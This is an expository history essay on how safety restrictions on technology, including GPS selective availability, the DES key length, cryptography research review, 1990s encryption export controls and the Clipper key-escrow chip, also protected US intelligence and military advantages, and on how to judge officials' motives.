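# Safety restrictions on technology that also protected government intelligence and military advantages

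## How a safety restriction can protect a government's own advantage

In 1995, military GPS receivers could be much more accurate than civilian ones using the same satellites, because the US Department of Defense put deliberate errors into the signal and gave its own forces encryption keys to remove them. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the specified accuracy as 100 metres for civilians and 16 metres for the military. These figures slightly overstate the gap because they use different measures. About 95 percent of civilian horizontal readings fall within 100 metres of the true position, while only half of military three-dimensional readings fall within 16 metres.

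Since the 1970s, governments have similarly restricted cryptography research, exports of encryption software, high-resolution satellite images and, most recently, AI models, arguing that criminals or hostile states would misuse them. Governments have mostly continued to use the same technologies themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models.

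The safety rationale for such a limit is its stated purpose of protecting the public or the nation from attackers. A state advantage is a capability that a government has and others lack, or have only in weaker form. A state exemption is the provision or practice that lets the government use what it denies to others. The GPS error involved all three. Cases like it are hard to judge because a safety rationale and a state advantage usually support the same rule, so one cannot tell from the rule alone which of them motivated the officials who wrote it.

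### The argument from offense advantage

Officials who restrict a technology for safety's sake generally assume, whether or not they say so, that it has an offense advantage, meaning that once widely available it will help attackers more than defenders. Their argument has three premises.

1. If anyone can have the technology, attackers gain more from it than defenders do.
2. Limiting access slows the attackers down.
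3. The limit costs defenders less than the attacks it prevents would have cost them.

Whether a restriction slows attackers depends on whether they can get the same technology or a substitute elsewhere. Economists and trade lawyers call it foreign availability when suppliers outside the restricting state's control sell or give away the same technology. Something similar happened with GPS. By 1995, ground stations that broadcast corrections for the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals were so widespread that the National Research Council thought the error would soon be useless against a precision attack.

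A limit on encryption can weaken people's defences against eavesdropping. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper must try. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need more than two years for a 56-bit key. Whoever caps the key length therefore determines how much computing power it takes to read other people's messages, and the organisation with the most computers is best able to supply it.

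In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of exported encryption through export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign persons. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), products with 40-bit keys generally qualified for the lighter of two licensing systems, run by the Department of Commerce. Stronger products for keeping messages secret mostly stayed on the Munitions List, where the State Department had no deadline and could refuse a licence on very general grounds. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) concluded that 40-bit keys gave users virtually no protection. A foreign company that bought the permitted product was therefore exposed to any competent thief as well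 as to American intelligence.

Even if all three premises are true of some technology, they don't settle whether the government that imposes the limit should be bound by it. The premises compare attackers with defenders, and a government can be either. A police force that keeps a dangerous tool to protect the public is a defender, while an intelligence service that uses the tool to break into foreign networks is an attacker from the foreigners' point of view. Supporters of an exemption also need to argue that the state's own use does more good than harm, and that the state can keep its version from leaking. Governments that consider a technology dangerous sometimes bind themselves too. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agreed to give up biological weapons rather than reserve them for their own armies.

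The better a technology is for attack, the more an intelligence service or an army will want it. Evidence that it is useful for attack could therefore lead a sincere regulator to restrict it for everyone, or a self-interested one to restrict it but exempt the government.

Encryption is a defensive technology, but officials called it dangerous because criminals and hostile armies could use it to hide their communications. In that dispute, the government was the party trying to break through the defense.

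### Slayton's objection

Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, disputed the opening premise that a technology favours attackers. She argued that nobody can say whether "cyberspace" favours attack, because the balance is not a fixed property of a technology. She proposed calculating benefit minus cost for the attacker and for the defender, then comparing the two. The benefits and costs on each side depend on who the parties are, what they want and how well they run their organisations.

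She granted that complexity gives attackers a statistical advantage. If both sides are searching a large program for randomly scattered flaws, the defender is unlikely to find and repair every flaw before the attacker finds one. But defenders have complete access to their own systems, can scan them continually and can install repairs promptly, and software makers can check for common errors before they sell anything. She argued that much of what looks like an advantage of attack is bad management by defenders.

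Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious code that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimated that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the programme back by less than three months. The expensive part was learning how the centrifuges worked, which required human spies. She added that comparing costs alone is misleading, because both sides valued Iran's programme at much more than either spent.

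One operation against one enrichment plant is weak evidence for a general theory. Slayton herself accepted that breaking into information systems, unlike wrecking machinery, is easy and fairly cheap, and several of these restrictions affected the theft of information. Scholars have not generally adopted her view either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, found that they leaned towards thinking attackers have the advantage but had reached no consensus.

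It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Maschmeyer argued in *Deception and Detection* (2025) that automation will favour defenders, because AI models recognise patterns well but struggle with the creative deception that an attack requires. The claim about deception could soon be outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski (August 2026) found mixed evidence: AI has made intrusion attempts much cheaper, but the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default credentials.

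The doubts about Stuxnet don't change the point that the offense-defense balance depends on particular actors, including the government. Slayton observed that a state that secretly stockpiles software flaws for later use leaves its own critical infrastructure open to anyone else who finds them. A government that exempts itself from a restriction can therefore worsen the balance it cites to justify restricting everyone else.

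### Pretext, mixed motive and an agency with two missions

A stated reason is a pretext when it did not influence the decision and another reason did. Motives are mixed when both safety and the wish to keep a state advantage influenced the decision. If either reason would have been enough by itself, officials would have acted the same way without the safety reason, even though it influenced them. Asking whether they would have done so therefore does not reliably distinguish mixed motives from pretext. A restriction can also leave a government with an advantage that none of its officials sought.

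For some agencies, a mixed motive is almost part of the job. The US National Security Agency (NSA) works for the defence department and has two missions. One is signals intelligence, which is gained by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The other, once called information assurance and now cybersecurity, is to protect the country's national security information and systems from theft or damage. The NSA (2019) called the two missions "interconnected" in a flyer about its work. In 2004 it openly stated an interest in advantage, telling visitors to its website that the missions together promoted a single goal, "information superiority for America and its Allies".

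For most of the history of codes, breaking an adversary's communications rarely conflicted with protecting one's own. Buchanan explains in *Nobody But Us* that American codebreakers in the Second World War could attack the German Enigma machine while guarding their own SIGABA machine because the two sides used different equipment. Now an adversary's army, the US government and ordinary households may all run Windows. A flaw that lets the NSA into the army's computers also lets a competent rival into the government's and households' computers, and fixing it shuts out the NSA along with everyone else.

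The President's Review Group, a panel that advised President Obama on surveillance in 2013, thought that keeping surveillance and defence in one agency created potential conflicts of interest. Staff who had found a way into a device might be "reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". The panel also noticed a bias in how managers see results, because a successful interception produces intelligence that reaches senior people, while successful defence usually produces nothing dramatic. It recommended moving the defensive directorate into a separate agency.

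Obama did not accept the Review Group's advice, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016), and the NSA did the opposite. CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* covered a plan to fold the defensive directorate into a reorganised agency, whose defensive chief promised that "the mission will continue". There was a respectable case for keeping the offensive and defensive specialists together. The Review Group itself acknowledged that people learn by both breaking into systems and blocking break-ins, and it wanted the two groups to keep cooperating even in separate agencies.

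When an agency responsible for both interception and protection advises on a widely used technology, its advice will normally affect both missions, and its officials may be sincere about protection. None of this proves that the NSA favoured interception in any particular decision.

The agency handles this conflict through an idea called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", the belief that it can exploit a given weakness and no one else can. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of an encryption flaw that can't be exploited without four acres of supercomputers in the basement. In his view, the agency has no legal or ethical duty to try to repair such a flaw and may exploit it to keep Americans safe. If the belief is correct, the two missions no longer conflict, because the weakness exposes Americans only to their own government. But the agency could misjudge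 other people's abilities, which are also secret, and by 2017 Buchanan thought such exclusive weaknesses were becoming harder to find and use.

### Four tests of a stated reason

The form of a restriction does not reveal its motive. In each case, evidence of the motive can come from the reason officials gave in public, the reason given in their internal or declassified papers, who was exempt, and what had changed when the restriction ended.

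The public reason shows what officials were willing to defend, and it matters whether that reason was public safety or national security. A public safety reason concerns crime, terrorism and accidents that harm ordinary people. A national security reason concerns the state's position against foreign powers, and it can openly include the state's advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian GPS accuracy in the late 1970s for national security reasons, so it would be odd to accuse them of hiding a military interest.

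Different officials may also defend the same rule in different terms. *The Encryption Debate* (Best 1998), a paper for the US Congress, describes how the FBI director argued for encryption limits by pointing to drug lords and terrorists, while foreign intelligence got much less attention. But the intelligence case was also public. A House committee warned in 1997 that unrestricted exports "could significantly degrade the technological advantage presently held by U.S. combat forces". Public statements can show which reason officials emphasized most, and to whom, but not which reason decided the policy.

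An internal memo in which officials dismiss the danger they are describing to the public would be strong evidence of pretext. Without such a memo, interviews can help. After speaking to senior officials in the 1990s, the National Research Council's committee on cryptography concluded that the export rules were meant mainly to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Influence over companies is hard to describe as direct protection from attackers. The absence of an incriminating paper proves little, because the agencies with the most to hide decide which papers to release, and people write memos to win arguments as well as to record their reasons.

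Exemptions are easier to check because they often appear in the rules themselves. A state exemption shows who keeps the capability and who loses it. It does not by itself show whether the government was sincere, because a government that honestly feared a technology might still trust its own staff with it. Exemptions for private parties can be more informative. Under the 1990s rules, American-controlled firms abroad and banks of any nationality could generally get licences to use strong encryption internally, so officials evidently accepted that some defenders needed it badly. These licences are equally consistent with a policy of supplying trustworthy users and a policy of keeping strong encryption away from the people whose messages the NSA most wanted to read.

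When only one of the reasons for a restriction has weakened, whether the government lifts it can help show which reason mattered more. If the government lifts a limit after finding another way to keep its advantage, while the danger to the public is as great as before, the limit was probably meant mainly to protect that advantage. Keeping the limit after the danger has passed suggests the same motive. In most cases, the motives are harder to separate. When the United States removed the GPS error in May 2000, according to a technical account published by O'Reilly, threat assessments had found that removal would have minimal effect on national security, and the military was also upgrading its own use of the system. The motives are hardest to separate when the technology becomes available from foreign suppliers. Once a hostile army can buy it elsewhere, the limit no longer keeps it from attackers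 or preserves an advantage over them, so a government with either motive would have reason to lift the limit.

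## Cryptography research and the first disputes with the NSA, 1973 to 1984

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States belonged almost entirely to the government. Companies sold a few unclassified products, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), but the most advanced techniques were secret and served mainly the armed forces, diplomats and intelligence agencies. The NSA's historian, in an internal history later declassified, dated the academic study of cryptography from 1948, when Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published the mathematics now called information theory. For two decades there was almost no market for academic work on cryptography. In 1971, Lloyd's Bank asked IBM how to secure transactions from a cash dispenser, and IBM sent it Lucifer, a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel.

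Federal offices had a similar need because they were keeping more and more unclassified records on computers. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set computing standards for those offices, wanted a single cipher they could all use. It asked the NSA to help judge the candidates.

### How the Data Encryption Standard got a 56-bit key

NBS asked industry for proposals in May 1973, got few, and asked again in August 1974. IBM then submitted a cipher developed from Lucifer, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). The NSA was more involved than this account suggests. It had begun designing its own cipher when a deputy director of the agency learned that Walter Tuchman's group at IBM was reworking Lucifer. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the cipher.

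The decision to help NBS divided the NSA. Those in favour argued that securing American communications was more important in the long run than reading the enemy's. Censors have blacked out the opposing case. After the agency decided to help, its staff discussed what the historian called "minimizing the damage". They thought that one influential cipher might drive out its competitors, leaving the NSA with fewer systems to worry about.

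The NSA and IBM also discussed the key's length. One released copy of the history shows only that they "compromised" on 56 bits. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes a fuller text, in which the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The National Research Council measured the reduction from 128 bits, the length in IBM's original version, so the two accounts apparently start from different stages of the design.

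Changing a key's length by eight bits changes the work of trying every key by a factor of 256. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would need about 20 hours to try every 56-bit key, under five minutes for 48-bit keys, and about seven months for 64-bit keys.

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS) issued the cipher in 1977 as the *Data Encryption Standard*, or DES. A few months later, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper estimating that a $20 million machine could find a key in roughly a day, according to the summary in O'Reilly's *Breaking DES*. Over five years of use, that comes to about $11,000 a key, before running costs. A large intelligence agency could have raised the money, but few criminals could have.

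Other experts doubted the estimate. At an NBS workshop on the question in August 1976, NBS officials said that their existing computers would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a special machine could do it in six months to ten years and would cost $10 million to $12 million, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. One scientist expected that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. At a second workshop, on which NBS also reported, a participant put the price at $200 million and predicted that nobody would ever build one. Others claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. If they were right, even a $200 million machine would cost $2 million a decade later, so the experts were disagreeing about when DES would become weak. A private group built such a machine in 1998.

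A short key was also hard to replace once people had bought equipment that used it. When the NSA proposed a more sophisticated cipher in 1987, the banks asked it not to replace DES because they had spent so much on it. Diffie (1998) thought that even the most convincing proof that DES was insecure would not outweigh the world's investment in DES equipment.

### The changes that made DES stronger

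The NSA also influenced the cipher's substitution tables, or S-boxes. DES scrambles a block of text in 16 rounds, and in each round the tables replace small groups of bits with other groups. If the tables are badly chosen, an attacker may find a mathematical shortcut instead of having to try every key. IBM would not publish all its reasons for the design, saying that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information and that the agency had asked for secrecy. Critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages at will.

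The suspicion faded in 1990, when academic researchers independently discovered differential cryptanalysis. An attacker using this method encrypts pairs of texts that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the rounds. If the tables turn some differences into predictable ones too often, the results reveal parts of the key. The DES tables resisted the method unusually well, and an attacker still needed the encrypted versions of about 140 trillion blocks of chosen text. The National Research Council concluded that some of the NSA's suggested changes appeared to have strengthened DES against this attack, which was not widely known in the 1970s.

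So the NSA made one standard both weaker and stronger. The historian quoted in *Data Encryption Standard* wrote that the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher "against all except brute-force attacks", which try every key. An agency that wanted a cipher only the richest organisations could break would have asked for much the same thing, because trying every key takes money, while clever mathematicians anywhere can find a shortcut. This is the reasoning behind NOBUS, though the word doesn't appear in these accounts. But a bargain between the NSA's codebreakers and the staff who protected communications could have produced the same cipher without anyone planning that result.

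The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cleared the NSA of tampering. It found that the agency had "convinced IBM" that a shorter key was sufficient and that IBM had made all the decisions. Both findings are compatible with the declassified history, but the committee's public summary left out that the NSA had wanted an even shorter key. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and the committee noted that the NSA had recommended the cipher to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. That recommendation is good evidence that the agency thought DES would keep out ordinary thieves, but it is no evidence that DES would keep out the NSA.

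### Public keys, the Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

Two people who wanted to write in cipher used to need a safe way, such as a courier, to exchange a secret key first. In November 1976, Diffie and Hellman published a way to agree on a key over an open line. In an example with small numbers, Alice and Bob publicly choose 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 4, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 4. Bob secretly picks 3, does the same and sends 10. Alice then raises Bob's 10 to the power of 4, and Bob raises Alice's 4 to the power of 3. Each divides the result by 23 and gets a remainder of 18, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 4 and 10. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to work out the key from what the eavesdropper sees.

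Neither man had used classified material, but the NSA "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", according to an internal history that Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* quotes. Hellman had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for basic research. In the spring of 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF to discuss the grants. John Pasta, who ran its mathematical and computer research, let the NSA comment on proposals but refused to give it control over them. That year Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published RSA, a public-key system he had invented with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The NSF had helped pay for their work too.

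In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from Joseph Meyer about a symposium where Hellman's group was to speak. Meyer warned that papers on cryptography might fall under the export rules for weapons, and that authors might need government approval to publish. He gave only his home address, but a journalist at *Science* soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The symposium went ahead. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman read out his students' papers while they stood silently beside him, as he recalled in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. The government took no action.

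The Senate committee decided that Meyer had written on his own initiative, and the NSA's historian agreed. But the historian also wrote that the NSA had "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". The agency discussed several methods, including using the export rules, and Meyer was the chief advocate of that method there. His superiors probably didn't send him, but he was threatening scientists with an idea they had been considering.

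The government had firmer legal power over inventors. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978, six months after the university applied for a patent on his encryption device. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office didn't say why it had issued the order, how long it would last, or how he could appeal.

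That April, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also received an order. They had invented the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that they could also adapt for telephones. It offered only moderately high security, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. It is hard to see how anyone could use a voice scrambler to attack a person, so any harm would have come from preventing eavesdroppers, including the NSA, from understanding conversations.

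### Inman's argument

Admiral Bobby Inman had become director of the NSA at almost the same time that Meyer sent his letter. He asked senior staff for options, and they suggested doing nothing, seeking a new law, or seeking voluntary cooperation. The codebreakers of G Group, whose targets included Third World countries, preferred to do nothing, because a public argument might prompt those countries to buy better cipher machines. Inman chose to seek a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. The bill made no progress because both Congress and President Carter's White House wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade.

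In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by any NSA director, to an association of military communications engineers. He said that uncontrolled publication was a serious danger to the national interest, and that the NSA would have stopped intercepting foreign signals long ago if it had never broken a code.

His argument is strongest where publication could end such a success. Suppose a foreign army relies on a cipher the NSA can read, and a professor who has never heard of that cipher publishes a general method for breaking others like it. The army's engineers read the article and change their machines. The NSA may lose a source that took years to develop, and retracting the article would not restore it. Nor could the NSA have warned the professor beforehand without revealing what it was reading. Even responsible scholars are therefore badly placed to judge the danger of their own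 work.

Publication could also expose American codes. The government still used some cipher machines designed soon after the Second World War, and Wallerstein reported that the NSA was planning equipment to last until 2030. A published breakthrough could make all of this equipment obsolete sooner. Holding back a few papers seems a small loss by comparison, though under Inman's draft bill the delay could have lasted five years. In his speech, Inman asked mainly for a dialogue with scholars. He said the government might occasionally have to restrict extremely sensitive technology, but accepted that it might have to allow free exchange in all but the most difficult cases.

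Inman's argument leaves out what the public would lose. American companies were starting to send money and records over wires, and Wallerstein pointed out that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by altering the data. Strong commercial encryption was one defence against this, so too much secrecy could damage national security. Inman was also asking outsiders to trust the NSA, which could not show them its evidence and would benefit if they agreed.

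### How the voluntary review worked

Inman spent an hour with a hostile faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, without making progress. The vice chancellor then asked the faculty what they would do if they supposed that Inman was telling the truth. They began to discuss compromises and suggested a neutral intermediary. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, took that role and formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

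The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge whether secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return the papers promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the President's science adviser would choose three. Authors could ignore both the agency's requests and the committee's advice.

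Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. He also expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. Hellman voted for the proposal after Inman spoke to him privately.

Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security problems in two. Wallerstein wrote that everyone involved was satisfied with how those problems were resolved. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the agency had asked for only a few changes and that there was apparently no lasting chilling effect on research. The NSA also helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted.

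These results count against Inman's more alarming claims, though not decisively, because authors could have kept their most sensitive work from the NSA. But MIT, where Rivest worked, routinely sent the agency all its cryptography papers, so researchers staying away doesn't fully explain the low count. The NSA complained that a "blockbuster" paper might reach the public before the agency could object. Since the scheme let authors publish regardless, such a paper might have reached the public even after an objection.

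The most important breakthroughs, public-key cryptography and RSA, were published before the scheme existed. If Inman was right, their publication should have hurt the NSA badly. But in 1979 a panel he had appointed found that G Group's codebreaking was at an all-time peak, although it worried that public researchers were producing technology once available only to specialists. Any damage may have come later, and records of it may still be secret. The NSA also benefited from RSA, which it later used to exchange keys in the STU-III, a secure telephone. Inman came to think that he should have been less concerned. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would have taken more interest in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

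### Motives for the key length and the research limits

Inman publicly defended limits on research by saying that the NSA needed to read foreign messages, and his staff said the same in private. This was not a pretext, since he openly asked the public to help preserve a state advantage. He didn't claim that the danger came from criminals, though he may have exaggerated it.

The length of the DES key is more suspicious. Officials said publicly that 56 bits were enough, but the NSA had privately pressed for 48. The released passages don't explain why, but a shorter key gives users no extra protection, and the agency was talking at the time about limiting the damage DES would do. The NSA's wish to read messages very probably influenced the key length. But the work on the S-boxes makes it equally hard to believe that protection was only a cover story, so mixed motives fit the evidence best.

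The government exempted itself from both restrictions. DES was for unclassified data, and the government protected classified information with other ciphers. The NSA's own mathematicians continued the kind of research that the agency wanted professors to submit for review.

The government withdrew the secrecy orders within months, after protests. Neither the supposed danger nor the NSA's interest had changed, so the withdrawal reveals less about which of them the orders were meant to protect. The NSA found other ways to influence the field. In 1980 it objected to NSF grants for Adleman and Rivest and offered to fund such research itself, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies should fund the field. In 1982 NBS began work on a public-key standard, then dropped it at the NSA's request, according to GAO's *Communications Privacy*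 (1993). In 1984 a presidential directive made the NSA's director responsible for approving security standards for sensitive but unclassified government information, which gave the NSA a large say in whether the government would adopt a cipher that professors could by then publish.

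## Limits on encryption exports and the key escrow plan, 1991 to 2000

In 1991 Americans could buy, write or use a cipher of any strength without permission, but exports were restricted. The arms-export regulations put "cryptographic systems, equipment, assemblies, modules, integrated circuits, components or software" on the Munitions List, alongside missiles and tanks, if the product could keep information secret. Exporters needed permission from the State Department, which relied mainly on the NSA's advice. The two agencies also claimed control over programs that contained no cryptography but let a customer add a cipher, although the National Research Council pointed out that the regulations didn't mention such products.

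The export controls applied mainly to software that kept messages secret. Programs that check passwords or detect tampering use much the same mathematics, but from 1990 they came under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. Exporters were often too nervous to rely on those rules. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all its encryption code, including the parts that the identity checks needed.

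### The 40-bit agreement

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that a mass-market program would move to the Commerce Department's list automatically if it used 40-bit keys with either of two ciphers from RSA Data Security. The program could not let users change the cipher. If it used a public-key system to exchange its keys, the numbers in that system could be no longer than 512 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent its maker some test data and a key, and compared the encrypted result with the right answer. The department published these conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without seeking public comment.

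Nobody has explained convincingly why the limit was 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the number and supposed that it was a political compromise. Many outsiders believed that the NSA would approve for export only encryption it could easily break. The Council replied that, by this reasoning, the agency and the industry could never agree on a key length, because outsiders would take the NSA's consent to any length as proof that it was weak. This reply does not show that the outsiders were wrong.

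In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second, which gave the public a good measure of how secure each key length was. The machine had cost less than $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

| Key length | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second | Where the length was in use |
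|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | Software exported under the 1992 agreement |
| 56 bits | 9 days | DES |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years | The foreign edition of Lotus Notes |
| 80 bits | 430,000 years | The Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 120 billion billion years | Web browsers sold in American shops |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. The Foundation was lucky and found its first DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of them.

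Amateurs had broken 40-bit keys well before then. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to decrypt a test order sent through Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. A year later, breaking a 40-bit key took three and a half hours.

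Many Americans ended up with the weak version too, because companies disliked making and supporting two products. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in shops, but the free version on the internet, which far more people used, had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module and left American customers to replace it if they wanted stronger encryption. The Clinton administration wanted this effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration used export controls to influence what Americans could buy partly because it doubted it could limit domestic encryption directly.

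The policy also harmed companies in other ways. The National Research Council heard that intruders had broken into a multinational's customer-support offices in China and apparently copied documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage. But a Chinese company owned the site, so the site did not easily qualify for the licences that American-controlled firms could get.

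### Wiretaps and foreign intelligence

Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, made most of the public case for the controls. American police forces carried out about 1,200 court-ordered wiretaps a year. Best cites an estimate that investigators had met encryption in between 500 and 1,000 criminal cases over a few years. According to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997), Robert Litt, a Justice Department official, gave Congress two examples. Soviet handlers had told Aldrich Ames, their spy in the CIA, to encrypt the computer files he sent them. Ramzi Yousef, who had plotted to blow up American airliners in Asia, apparently kept details of the plan in an encrypted file.

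These were serious cases, but an export rule was an odd response to crime in the United States. Ames lived there and could legally have bought any cipher. Export controls could hinder people like him only if they made companies sell weak products to everyone. Freeh seems to have recognised this problem, and in September 1997 he told the Senate that manufacturers should have to build government access into encryption sold in the United States. Vice President Gore said afterwards that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed.

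The export limits served foreign intelligence directly. The National Research Council wrote that their ultimate goal was to "keep strong cryptography out of the hands of potential targets of signals intelligence". Senior intelligence officials had accepted that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run, but they hoped to delay that decline.

Best explained that the intelligence interest was a significant factor in the debate, but that officials could not fully analyse it in public for security reasons. As in Inman's day, the NSA could not show its evidence without revealing what it was reading, whereas a prosecutor could name a convicted terrorist. The NSA still acknowledged its interest. William Crowell, its deputy director, testified in July 1997 that immediate decontrol would "ultimately result in the loss of intelligence" and complicate the agency's work against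 military targets.

The intelligence case was most effective in closed briefings. In 1997 a bill to lift most export controls on encryption passed three committees of the House of Representatives with only minor amendments. The NSA and other agencies then briefed the National Security and Intelligence committees, and both committees rewrote the bill to put into law the restrictions it was meant to remove. The Intelligence Committee also added a ban on domestic sales of any encryption product that did not give authorised officials immediate access.

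Crowell often told audiences that 250 workstations would need 27 years to break a 56-bit key, and that agencies trying to stop a terrorist attack therefore could not rely on brute force. His figure was about right for workstations, but it was a poor guide to what a government could do with purpose-built machines, which experts had been discussing since 1976.

### The Clipper chip

Stewart Baker became the NSA's general counsel in 1992, near the end of the first Bush administration. In an interview with the law firm Poyner Spruill, he compared the encryption problem to a box of old, greasy car parts that he had to carry into the White House. He said Bush's officials wanted to know who would be blamed if it went wrong, while Clinton's officials took the parts out and started putting them together.

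In April 1993 they announced the result, an encryption chip for telephones called Clipper. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key and hands it over only under agreed conditions.

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent secret key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the new name of the National Bureau of Standards, held one component of that key, and the Treasury held the other. Either component was useless without its partner.
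2. When two people made a secure call, their telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit key and encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher whose design the NSA kept secret.
3. The chip also transmitted a block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the chip's serial number and the key for that call, which the chip had locked with its own permanent key.
4. Investigators who tapped the line could read the serial number and take it to NIST and the Treasury, along with a court order. Each then released its component.
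5. The investigators combined the components to get the chip's permanent key, used that to unlock the key for the call, and listened.

Baker said the government could also get keys for national security purposes, either through a court or another procedure that protected citizens' rights.

Clipper had advantages for people who trusted the American government. It protected calls from criminals and foreign spies far better than a 40-bit product did, and no corrupt official could decrypt a call alone. The government recommended the chip to others and also adopted it for its own sensitive but unclassified calls. But it asked other users to leave their keys with someone else, while its own departments held the government's keys.

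In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could encrypt a call with the NSA's cipher and still prevent investigators from unlocking it. Before a call started, the receiving chip tested the access field with a checksum, a short number that reveals errors in a block of data. The checksum had only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass, and a user could keep trying false blocks until one worked. Blaze later credited the agency with acknowledging the problems immediately, despite the embarrassment.

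The flaw did not end the plan, which continued in other forms for three years. Baker called the chip a commercial flop. It was expensive and politically controversial, and it was useless unless the person at the other end had bought one too. Companies particularly disliked having federal agencies hold the keys. In July 1994 the administration agreed to work on a system with private key holders, and in 1996 it began to call the idea "key recovery", stressing that customers might lose their own keys and want them back.

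At the end of 1996 the administration took commercial encryption off the Munitions List and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. Companies had to renew their licences every six months by showing progress. Products that already included key recovery could be exported with keys of any length, because by then officials were willing to allow even very strong encryption as long as investigators had a way to get the key.

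A group of cryptographers warned in 1997 that storing copies of so many keys would give thieves a new way to get at encrypted data. Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, illustrated foreign customers' objection by asking whether General Motors would buy a security product from Toyota if the Japanese government had guaranteed access to it. Also in 1997, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key recovery, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations.

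Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute and concluded that the policy failed mainly because the industry feared losing foreign customers. Eleven people's memories of events more than 20 years earlier are weak evidence, but only one of them, Richard George of the NSA, doubted that industry had much influence. Baker complained that nobody had looked closely at the companies' claim. He suggested that keys for products sold in Turkey could have stayed there under the control of Turkish courts, an arrangement that would have suited police forces well enough but been much less useful to the NSA.

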